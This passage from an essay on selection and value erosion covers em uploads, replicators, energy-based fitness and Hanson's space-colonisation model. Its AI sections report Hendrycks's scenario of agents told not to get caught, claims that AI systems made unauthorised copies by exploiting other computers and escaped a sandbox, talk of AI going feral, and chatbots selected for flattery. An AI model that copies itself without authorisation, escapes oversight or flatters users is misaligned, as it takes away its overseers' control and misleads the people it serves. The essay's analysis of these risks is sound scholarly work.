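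Shulman thinks such people already exist. Some believe they survive in anyone psychologically continuous with them, and so regard deleting a copy and starting another from last night's backup as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Others might care more about a cause than about themselves, like a soldier willing to die for her country.

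A group like this could save a worker at her most alert, run a fresh copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could raise productivity severalfold on quick tasks. The group could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as templates for the next "generation" and delete the rest. That would be cumulative selection, which exact copying alone doesn't provide.

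A superorganism could also prevent its values from drifting by replacing its members with the same saved state before experience changed them. It could limit its numbers without the help of a court. If it alone had some valuable skill, it would stop at 2,500 copies in the wage example and keep the surplus. A less disciplined clan with the same monopoly would go on to 10,000 and have no surplus. The clan would do four times as well measured in copies, but the superorganism would have money for its next experiment.

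Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values on a large scale has serious drawbacks. Copies who adapt to different jobs may become impossible to merge, and a clan that keeps returning to one saved state loses what its copies learned. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from sharing values. For example, a mind could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its expenses.

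Hanson's objection is strong against very large superorganisms, but his alternative would also erode the value people place on their own survival. Copies who keep a contract to end when their money runs out have to care less about surviving than most people do. In 1994 Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who thought of losing a copy as something like forgetting a party because they had been too drunk.

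### Whether numbers bring control

Caplan objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginal in the em economy. Humans would be outnumbered and do little of the work, but they would own a great deal, and Caplan says that robots would dominate them no more than workers dominate shareholders. If influence follows ownership, humans could keep directing the economy according to their values even as they became a tiny fraction of the population.

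The Overcoming Bias post replies, in effect, that owners keep their capital only if they can defend it. Political and violent power often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal title. The millions of Alices know they are about to lose their hardware and die, and most other clans can expect the same soon, so they all have good reason to join forces against the owners. Humans could keep their wealth only if whole clans regularly submitted to eviction. But if anyone could make uploads that obedient, a few people might use them to take over the world.

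Caplan also thinks Hanson's premises make expropriation likely. Fast ems would live through millennia in one human year, and if each em generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance of a seizure in a human year at about 40 per cent. That figure implies about a hundred generations with independent chances. The risk would be lower if the same laws and habits restrained every generation. Caplan, however, expects selection for docility to remove most of the danger.

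Even if everyone obeys the law, a society of uploads must decide whether to count individual copies or families of copies. *The Age of Em* says that "one em one vote" works badly, presumably because a clan could win an election by making enough copies beforehand. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of a later book by Bostrom, suggests giving each family of copies a fixed number of votes and a basic income, regardless of its size. Another commenter objects that most individuals might still live in the largest and poorest families.

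### What copying adds to the argument

Copying would let uploads multiply much faster than humans. A lineage needs a little over 13 doublings to grow from one member to 10,000. That takes about 330 years if it doubles every 25 years, as Malthus thought an unchecked human population would, and about 13 weeks if it doubles every week. Bostrom thinks an upload population might double in days or less. Hutterite families shrank within a few decades, long before selection could make large families the norm, but an upload clan could fill a market before anyone's habits had changed much.

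The speed helps less if the terms of competition change just as fast. Alice's clan shrinks because her programming language goes out of date, and Bob's clan may shrink later too. Demand for particular skills would come and go, so selection on them might have no lasting direction. A willingness to work for bare cost would be useful in nearly every job, so steady selection for it seems much more likely. Copying also makes inheritance far more reliable, though experience can still change a copy later.

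Hanson's argument assumes that uploads are feasible and that they arrive before other machines take over the work. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and programs built in other ways already do a good deal of paid intellectual work, so this order of events looks less likely than it did in 1994. His wage argument would apply to any worker that people could copy cheaply, but his predictions about values apply more narrowly because they start from the values of particular human beings.

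The argument also assumes that nobody limits copying. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson says that only population controls far more "Draconian" than China's could keep upload wages well above cost, and that preventing selection would also require strict limits on the number of copies of each individual. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he points out that if an em costs $10 a year to create and the wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden copies as slaves.

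Hanson prefers taxing copies to banning them, and would give the proceeds to people who lose out. In the wage example, a tax of 1 per copy would stop copying at 2,500 copies and raise 2,500 in revenue. But the copies would have nothing left after paying for tax and hardware, so selection for people who accept very little would continue. Shulman adds that a country with strict rules could fall behind one without them if upload economies doubled every few weeks. Caplan would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate, and if he's right, governments would have far more time to agree on limits.

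### Lives worth living

Hanson doesn't think an em's life would be bad. Ems might work 12 hours of a subjective day, but they need not suffer hunger, illness or physical pain, and their virtual surroundings could be beautiful. He judges their world partly by how many creatures find their lives worth living, and thinks it does well. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject such a future to parents thinking of disowning a child, and asks them to look closely at the child's life first.

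Caplan doubts that employers would treat ems so well. Hanson argues that employers today rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers, so it probably isn't very effective. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear worked very well on Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't. Hanson's prediction of good treatment therefore depends on ems having some way to refuse bad treatment.

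It also depends on why wages stop falling. If they stop because no template would accept less, the last copies hired have lives that their own template considers barely worth living. If they stop because hardware costs set the limit, some templates would have accepted even less, so their copies' lives are better than the minimum those templates would accept.

A template's consent is limited evidence that its copies would value their lives. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that egoists who don't identify with their copies might agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf. Selection for willingness to make copies would favour these egoists as much as people who love life even when it is hard.

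Bostrom wants more than contentment. Ems who work all day, enjoy it and have no interest in music or friendship would count in favour of Hanson's future, but Bostrom would still think their world had lost much of what gives life its value. Hanson and Bostrom would disagree less about the world of the outsourcers, because nobody there would be able to find life worth living.

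## Replicators: genes, ideas, organizations and AI systems as things that spread

In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, a language module could end up in use everywhere while the person it came from left no other trace. Someone who counted children, fortunes or whole minds would not record that as a success. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins offered a measure that would include it. He measured the success of replicators, which can be genes, tunes or habits, as long as their nature affects how many copies of them there are.

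### Replicators and interactors

Dawkins gave successful replicators three properties: longevity, fecundity and fidelity. They last a long time, they give rise to many copies, and the copies are accurate. A simple model combines all three. If a copy survives each round with probability s and gives rise to b new copies, of which a fraction f are exact, the expected number of exact copies is multiplied in each round by

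s + bf

An inscription in granite that nobody transcribes has an s close to 1 and a b of 0, so it lasts but doesn't spread. Suppose people who receive a chain letter send out 1.5 copies on average, garble one copy in five, and then throw the original away. The number of exact copies then grows by 20 per cent per round (0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If people garbled two copies in five, the number would shrink by 10 per cent per round.

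In 1980, the philosopher David Hull separated two roles in this process. A replicator passes on its structure, while an interactor deals with its environment as a single unit, and its success affects which replicators leave copies. For a bakery, the recipe is the replicator and the bakery is the interactor. Customers never see the recipe, but if they keep coming back for the bread, the owner opens more branches and gives each one the recipe. In an upload economy, the saved file would be the replicator and the running worker the interactor.

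Hull's distinction also prevents a misreading of Dawkins's word "selfish". All genes that exist today are selfish in the sense that they are the ones that left copies, and this includes the genes of a honeybee that dies defending its hive. The selfishness of replicators is therefore not evidence that the interactors carrying them are selfish.

Another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, objected that selection doesn't need replicators, only offspring that resemble their parents. Height isn't copied, for example, but if the people who become parents are on average 4 cm taller than the population, and their children keep half of that difference, the next generation will be 2 cm taller on average. If Godfrey-Smith is right, selection can act on a value such as generosity even if ideas change with every retelling and so are never really copied, as critics of Dawkins often complain, provided that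 the children or pupils of generous people are more generous than average.

### What the general version leaves out

One argument about replicators can cover genes, habits, firms and software, but it then no longer specifies how fitness is measured. We can count children or profits before we know who will win, but "spreading" only describes the result. If we say a slogan spread because it was a fit replicator, and our only evidence of its fitness is that it spread, the explanation is circular.

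The remedy, as with offspring in biology, is to predict success from traits we can observe independently of that success. For example, the claim that short slogans spread faster because people remember them could turn out to be false. An argument for value erosion has to explain who does the copying and why they would copy a particular value less. Without that explanation, "the values that spread best will win" is equally compatible with a future in which people are honest.

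The general version also has no common scale for comparing different kinds of replicator. A gene with a billion copies isn't ahead of a bank with a thousand branches unless they compete for something both need.

### Yudkowsky's seven conditions

Perry Metzger said that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) responded by asking how strong that pressure is. A new gene with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, because bad luck usually eliminates it while it is rare. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations, which matches the approximation 2 ln(N)/s for a population N of 100,000 and an advantage s of 0.03. In humans, that would be about 19,000 years. Complex adaptations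 need many such genes, some of which are useful only once others are common.

Yudkowsky concluded that evolution can build complex adaptations if things replicate, vary substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce, and inherit traits faithfully over many generations, and if those traits stay correlated with reproduction, births are frequent, and the process repeats many times.

Corporations do not meet the conditions of replication and inheritance. They occasionally spin off new firms, but much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, and in Yudkowsky's words, "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. He thought that even if corporations copied themselves as accurately as DNA, which has an error rate of about one in a hundred million per base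 per generation, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

Incompetent firms go bankrupt, which makes the surviving firms more competent on average. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. We are less likely to see stars that burned out quickly, but long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity. If one firm in eight survives, this selection provides three bits of information, one for each halving of the number of firms. A complicated feature of a firm may take hundreds of bits to specify, and nearly all of those come from the people who designed it.

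Self-copying nanodevices could have excellent inheritance but no variation. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology research, proposed encrypting their instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A copying error would then produce a useless device rather than a slightly different one. Assembly mistakes would not carry over to the next generation either, because each device passes on the original instructions.

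Yudkowsky allows for one exception, an assembly fault that reproduces itself, as when a robot arm fails to place a carbon atom and so builds another arm with the same fault. He supposes that the fault happens to speed up copying, so that the faulty device copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The ratio of faulty devices to normal ones would then take about a hundred million generations to double. The devices would run out of matter long before that. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even if each device consisted of one atom, 166 doublings would use them all up, in about two days. After that, a new device could be built only if an old one was destroyed, and devices made of diamond would hardly ever wear out.

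The correlation condition implies that selection does not favour values that benefit everyone. Yudkowsky points out that a gene that saves its whole species from extinction does not become more common relative to its rivals, since they survive too. Similarly, a country whose restraint prevents a world war also saves its more ruthless neighbours. Restraint therefore gains no share of the world, and it loses some if it put the country at a disadvantage.

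### When one round is enough

Nick Bostrom replied in the comments, though some copies of the thread omit his name. He accepted that the conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that selection could have important results without producing new ones. In his example, nanobots copy themselves until a separate circuit tells them to stop. A mutation only has to break that circuit for a nanobot's offspring to keep multiplying after the others have stopped. His other example was Hanson's space colonists, where a type that is very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier.

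Encryption should prevent the first example, unless the fault arises outside the encrypted instructions. It does not prevent the second, because the winning type already exists.

Values may likewise erode through sorting alone. Suppose that eight of ten firms refuse to sell their customers' data, and that a recession bankrupts six of those eight but neither of the other two. The share of firms that refuse falls from 80 to 50 per cent, even though no new firms have formed.

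| Yudkowsky's condition | To build a complex new trait | To lose a value that some units already lack |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Needed | Not needed if units can grow or fail |
| Variation in traits | Needed, with a continuing supply | Needed at the start |
| Variation in reproduction | Needed | Any difference in success will do |
| Lasting correlation | Needed over many generations | Needed until holders are few |
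| Faithful inheritance | Needed over many generations | Units must keep their values, or successors must inherit them |
| Frequent births | Needed | Not needed |
| Many iterations | Needed | Not needed if the difference is large |

Yudkowsky's post is therefore a good argument against expecting corporations to evolve complex mechanisms for ruthlessness without human designers, but it doesn't show that scrupulous corporations will survive.

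### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

He illustrates this with a story he calls speculative, in which companies give AI agents goals and constraints on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less careful one tells them not to get caught. The second kind generally does better because it can do everything the first kind can, plus some illegal things. Competition leads other companies to adopt similar agents and to cut back on human supervision, which costs money.

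Extra options are not always an advantage, though. If customers can tell that an agent might cheat them, they may refuse to deal with it or demand a lower price, and its owner would earn more with an agent that couldn't cheat. Hendrycks's argument works best where nobody can tell in advance which agents might cheat.

Hendrycks also argues that AI could evolve extremely fast, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. A billion generations in 70 years is one every 2.2 seconds. At that speed, a 3 per cent advantage would spread in 768 generations, or about half an hour. But this is the speed of copying, and selection can't work faster than differences in success appear. If buyers need three months to find out which of two agents serves them better, 768 rounds of selection would take 192 years. Testing whether a program solves a puzzle may take seconds, but finding out whether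 an agent's scruples cost its owner money could take years.

Hendrycks's story also changes its measure of fitness. It begins with companies choosing whichever agents serve them best, but later describes the agents "most effective at propagating themselves". Spreadsheet programs spread to nearly every office because buyers found them useful, without any drive to propagate themselves. The step from useful agents to selfish ones therefore requires either that selfishness be useful to buyers or that buyers lose control over which agents get copied.

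### Breeders and blind selection

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks relies on a minimal definition of natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which requires only that individuals vary, that they differ in fitness, and that their differences are heritable. Very different processes satisfy this definition. Boudry and Friederich place them in what Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space, whose dimensions include how faithful the copying is and how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits. Empires, for example, grow at each other's expense without having clear offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

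AI development is far from the standard case. Developers borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people with some foresight direct the process.

Dogs have varied, inherited traits and have reproduced at different rates for thousands of years, yet most are friendly, because people killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked them. The criterion for domestication is human control over reproduction, a criterion that *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces to the second half of the nineteenth century. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) uses this criterion to count house cats as only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. He counts AI systems as still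 very much domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

Boudry doesn't think competition between companies changes this, as long as customers want safe products. Aviation and nuclear power became much safer in competitive industries. But he attributes the safety of nuclear power largely to public fear and complains that the resulting regulation is excessive. Nuclear power is therefore a better example of political pressure than of competition. Airline passengers also want safety for their own sake, and buyers have less reason to pay for it when the harm falls on strangers.

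In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a simulation in which programs compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem scenario. It produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, that nobody had selected for.

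Müller and his co-authors think some current methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and then tests the new versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests, so the process is breeding. That is correct, but breeders get whatever their tests reward. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) warns that if a test is mistaken, more capable self-improving systems may reach the behaviour it favours sooner, without correcting the mistake.

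Müller and his co-authors also doubt that domestication is reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk, which didn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that runs a business has many more ways to thwart its owner.

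Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers of complex systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but a billion tasks would produce about a thousand. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants this risk but says that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. Unlike a badly bred dog, however, a flawed AI system can run in a million places at once.

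### Breeding can erode values too

When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for docility, while platforms that use its model select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that all of them are still breeders with their own purposes, like the thousands of farmers who developed medieval crops. He compares the possible harms to those of cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive.

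This is a good reply to the claim that blind selection is already acting on AI, but it doesn't answer the argument for value erosion, because people who breed for profit or attention can eliminate a value as thoroughly as nature can. Dog breeders gave pugs faces so flat that many have trouble breathing. Breeders also compete with each other. If a developer insists on a chatbot that tells customers unwelcome truths, and those customers leave for one that flatters them, candour becomes less common even though both chatbots are tame.

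Both sides agree that blind selection among highly capable AI systems would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as showing that some AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents using OpenAI models had already escaped from a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a serious loss of control over behaviour, but it would be a failure of domestication, as defined, only if people also lost control over which systems leave successors.

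Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and his co-authors warn that any imperfect attempt at eradication selects for systems that evade it. Another of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs differ from wolves because they keep many of the traits that people bred into them. Feral AI systems would likewise start with the traits their developers had selected for, and selection would take time to change them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to require controls on its replication.

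### Which part of an AI system spreads?

Suppose a company replaces a blunt chatbot with a flattering one, its sales rise, and its competitors make their own chatbots more flattering. How we describe the outcome depends on which unit we count.

If the unit of selection is a set of weights, the blunt chatbot has died out and the flattering one may be running in a million exact copies. Like the members of an upload clan, these copies are identical, so selection can't favor some over others until somebody modifies some of them.

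If the unit is the product line, it has survived, but its traits have changed. Successive models resemble each other because the same company reuses data and methods, but the company can alter any trait on purpose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in a release about *Evolvable AI*, says such systems could also inherit acquired traits, which genes normally don't allow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends assessing whole lineages as well as individual systems, because a fault that one version acquires may persist in its successors.

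If the unit is the firm, fitness is measured by profit or market share, and Penrose's and Winter's objections about firms apply here too.

The fourth candidate is the behaviour itself. Flattery has spread between product lines that share no weights, and it could keep spreading after every chatbot that now has it is gone. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow from each other, because lines of descent become tangled. That is a problem if we are tracking models, but not if we are tracking a behaviour, since borrowing is how the behaviour gets copied.

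Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Boudry infers that today's AI systems have no interests of their own that deception could serve. He may be right, but a chain letter has no interests either, and it still spreads. Behaviour seems the most useful unit for studying value erosion, because we can ask directly whether candour is becoming rarer without first deciding whether any machine wants anything.

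### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI system were selfish or escaped control. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less to withhold if they object.

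Suppose a government spends 100 on a school, and the pupils later pay an extra 150 in tax. A government that cares about education gains 50. If machines then do most of the work and the pupils pay only an extra 20, the same government loses 80. Its concern for education hasn't changed, but holding that value has become a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

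Success here means an institution's revenue and power, and the institution doesn't need to have offspring. There are only about two hundred states, and few disappear, so sorting between them would be slow. Most of the change would have to come from imitation and from leaders' incentives, so it would belong mainly to the transmission term in the Price equation.

Votes and property could protect people who are no longer needed as workers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments spend a large part of their budgets on them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such protections also depend on the wider system. For example, a rich industry can lobby to change the law, and a government can use AI to police its citizens without the cooperation of human officers. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a population in which hardly anyone is needed for work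 would have no such allies.

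## Resource capture and speed: selection without offspring, on Earth and in space

A government can double its revenue without creating a second government, and some plants can spread over a hillside without producing a separate plant. Counting offspring misses this kind of success. Some biologists have therefore measured fitness by energy, and Hanson has measured it by the speed at which colonists move from star to star. Unlike "spreading", energy and speed can be defined physically before the competition starts. But a competitor's values may change as it grows, and a fast competitor may leave nobody behind to act on its values.

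### Competition for energy

The biophysicist Alfred Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, started from Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that living things compete above all for available energy. *What did Lotka really say?* points out that the word "available" matters. A warm lake, for example, contains a lot of heat, but no fish can live on it. Lotka argued that the advantage goes to organisms that are best at capturing available energy and directing it to uses that preserve their species.

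If the supply of energy is fixed, a species can gain only by taking energy from others or by wasting less. If some source is untapped, a species can also gain by tapping it, which increases the total flow of energy through living things. Lotka's example was American farming, which produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the same land could feed twice as many people, with no more plants in the fields at any one time.

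Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make the total flow of energy through the living world as large as the constraints allow. We can't predict from that total which species will win, because a tree that shades out a more productive grass gets more energy while reducing the total. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, reads Lotka as equating fitness with the ability to obtain energy, which gives each competitor its own score.

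Lotka thought it only probable that evolution as a whole would follow his principle, because selection acts on existing types and something else has to produce them. He also admitted that he had not worked out what "compatible with the constraints" meant.

### Two fields of grass

In *Energy and Evolution*, the biologist Leigh Van Valen (1976) wanted to define fitness by energy instead of offspring. He imagined two grass seedlings, each of which sends up new shoots until it fills a field. In one field the shoots stay connected, and in the other the connections disappear. The first field then has one plant and the second has perhaps thousands, so if we count individuals, the second seedling seems thousands of times fitter. Van Valen thought the biological difference was trivial, since both grasses have captured a field's worth of energy.

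He measured fitness by control of trophic energy, which animals get from food and green plants get mainly from sunlight. More exactly, he equated fitness with what he called expansive energy, the part available for growth and reproduction after maintenance, waste and reserves. He put this at about 2 per cent of trophic energy for both a modern human and a palm. Someone who eats twice as much as her neighbour and uses the extra energy to run marathons is therefore no fitter by this measure.

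Van Valen treated every resource other than energy as a surrogate for it. A desert plant, for example, has more sunlight than it can use, and it competes for water only because water lets it use more of that sunlight. He expected organisms to evolve to give up space whenever doing so gained them energy. On this view, territory is also a stand-in for energy, so a colonist who captured a star but could not use its light would gain nothing.

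He also described selection that needs neither births nor deaths among the competing units. He called it expansion, a change in the size of a unit that persists. His example, in which the units are populations, came from a 1972 study. It projected that the gene variants for blood group A would become slightly rarer worldwide over about 35 years, because the populations where they were uncommon were growing faster. Van Valen later made expansion the general case in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, where he described natural selection as fitness causing some units to expand more than others.

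The blood groups did not cause this change. A value can likewise decline because its holders happen to live in slow-growing countries, even if the value has no effect on growth. That would not be value erosion, because holding the value would not have been a competitive disadvantage.

Van Valen thought the world's supply of trophic energy was roughly constant, so any species' gain was a loss for others. If he was right, holders of a value that puts them at a competitive disadvantage lose energy when their rivals expand. If Lotka's untapped sources exist, they may keep all the energy they have while their share of the total shrinks. Biologists have not settled the matter. In *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2025) attribute contrasting predictions about adaptation to different assumptions about whether life is in a steady state or has expanded over its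 history. They also describe a school that defines fitness as the energetic equivalent of surviving offspring per generation, a measure that still depends on offspring.

### A forest with one root system

Plants are hard to count because, as Godfrey-Smith (2018) puts it in *Philosophy of Biology*, we have to decide when there is a new thing and when there is only more of the same. His example is the quaking aspen. A wood of what look like hundreds or thousands of trees can be a single genetic individual, whose stems have all grown from one root system. The largest known aspen clone, Pando in Utah, is probably between 12,000 and 37,000 years old. If fitness means number of offspring, thousands of years of growth could have raised Pando's fitness only by giving it the chance to set more seed.

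In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed measuring fitness by how well lineages persist, with clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems in mind. In *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction*, he argued that models based on variation and persistence can accommodate communities and ecosystems, which the usual models cannot fully do.

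Many biologists would say growth and persistence are not enough for natural selection, because Lewontin's definition, which Papale (2021) describes as the benchmark since 1970, also requires heredity. Heredity normally means offspring resemble their parents, so something without offspring has no heredity. A granite boulder outlasts a sandstone one, and a puddle grows in the rain, but neither has evolved by natural selection.

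Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, replies that reproduction does two separate jobs, producing new members of a population (generation) and preserving what earlier members were like (memory). He argues that other processes can do both without any parent having particular offspring. But he regards both jobs as necessary, so his argument covers the aspen, whose new stems carry the genes of the old ones, and excludes a boulder. Ecosystems are a harder case because someone has to show where the memory is. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, lists tumours and microbial communities among the systems that persist without clear reproduction at the relevant level.

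An argument for value erosion can use a lower standard, because it may require only sorting. We can treat a unit that persists as its own successor. In the Price equation, w is then the factor by which the unit grows, and Δz is the change in its own values. This makes growth a legitimate measure of success, but anyone making the argument still has to show that Δz is small. In the fourth century the Roman state went from persecuting Christians to banning pagan sacrifice while keeping most of its territory. The empire was a success if measured by persistence, though the religion of its earlier emperors was disappearing.

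### Hanson's race to the stars

Before Hanson, astronomers had used selection to predict that the galaxy would be peaceful. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that civilisations which could not give up material growth would not survive its limits, so highly ethical and spiritual ones would fill the galaxy. He was counting survival. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, counted speed and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He makes four main assumptions:

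- Colonists differ in their values, or their values change often enough to produce differences.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them.
- The wave of colonists travels for long enough, before it meets another wave, for the fastest to take over its leading edge.

He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and in the basic model he treats all stars as alike. The precedents he cites for selection on preferences are Hansson and Stuart, who counted descendants, and Blume and Easley, who measured wealth.

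In the model, a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches seeds, which are craft that can start new colonies. The distance a seed travels is x. The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, where s is the time spent at the oasis and v is the seed's speed. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next place is G = R/(CA), where R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. The strategy that wins at the leading edge solves this problem:

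maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

So colonists at the edge move forward as fast as they can while still replacing themselves.

Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that half of them fail in every 10 light-years, and that stopping takes no time. A colony that can afford 64 seeds can then send them 60 light-years and expect one to arrive, since 64 halved six times is 1. The table compares three launch dates:

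| | Launch after 50 years | Launch after 100 years | Launch after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds the colony can afford | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| Distance at which one should arrive | 20 light-years | 60 light-years | 80 light-years |
| Time per generation | 90 years | 220 years | 360 years |
| Average speed, as a fraction of light's | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Colonists who wait 100 years to launch win, because earlier colonists have the resources for too few seeds to go far, and later ones wait for growth that has already slowed.

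At a stable leading edge, G is exactly 1. If colonists there could expect two seeds to arrive, some could aim a little further, lose more seeds on the way and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and leave the others behind the edge, and this would continue until colonists at the edge could expect only one seed to arrive. In the example, 63 of every 64 seeds fail on average, and more than a third of colonies at the edge have no successor.

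Suppose that some cautious colonists send their 64 seeds only 50 light-years, so that two arrive. Each generation takes 200 years, so their average speed is 0.25 of the speed of light. After 2,200 years they are 550 light-years out, while the fastest colonists are 600 light-years out. If the cautious colonists have found enough empty stars, each of their original colonies has 2,048 descendant colonies in its newest generation, while each original fast colony has an average of one. The cautious colonists are far ahead in offspring, but none of them are at the leading edge. Selection at the frontier favors speed, and the number of offspring matters there only because it must not fall below one.

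Selection at the edge also favours tough seeds. If a better design halves the rate at which seeds fail, 8 of them are worth 64 ordinary ones at the same distance. In Hanson's larger example, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

Values that use up resources slow colonists only a little. If a colony in the example uses a tenth of its launch resources for concerts, it can launch about 58 seeds instead of 64. Doubling the number of seeds adds only 10 light-years to their range, so the range falls from 60 to about 58.5 light-years and the average speed falls by about 1.2 per cent. But the gap grows with distance, and when the fastest colonists have travelled 10,000 light-years, those who hold concerts are nearly 120 light-years behind.

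### Behind the leading edge

Colonists who use the fastest strategy can also fall behind through bad luck, such as a late launch or an awkward gap between stars. By then other colonies have taken the best oases, and some of the latecomers' seeds arrive at oases that are already occupied. Hanson calculates that each generation behind the edge waits longer before launching and, on average, falls further back.

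He also finds that these later generations increase in number. Suppose colonists want descendants near the edge, and value a colony one step further back half as much. Dropping back a step is then as good as keeping up only if it produces two successful colonies instead of one. In Hanson's equilibrium, colonists compare places this way, so the generations that fall back have more successors.

Most of the volume that colonists have passed through is far behind the front because the front is thin. If colonization has spread 10,000 light-years in every direction and its active front is 100 light-years thick, the front makes up about 3 per cent of the volume. At ten times the radius and the same thickness, it makes up 0.3 per cent. A theory that predicts only what happens at the front therefore leaves out nearly all of that volume.

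Hanson argued in 1998 that colonists would keep the preferences that selection had favoured at the front. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The region behind the front would have few inhabitants and large amounts of matter that nobody had found worth exploiting quickly.

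Hanson meant this to fit what astronomers see. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. But he accepts that an empty sky is not puzzling if colonisation almost never starts, so it is weak evidence that selection for speed has happened anywhere. His model also predicts a wall of activity at the colonisation front, possibly very far away, and finding that would be much better evidence.

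He says the model's most serious omission may be slower waves with different preferences. If a second wave starts at the same place and moves at 79 per cent of the speed of the first, it reaches about half the volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. Its members might live on resources that the first wave found too slow to use. The 1998 model therefore doesn't show that the values that prevail at the front will also prevail behind it.

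### Colonists who stay put

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) tries to describe the lives of our descendants in a million years. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. In this scenario, colonists at the front grow as fast as they can, ignore what happens to an oasis after they leave, and spend very little on anything that doesn't help them launch seeds. Hanson thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives. He gives his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

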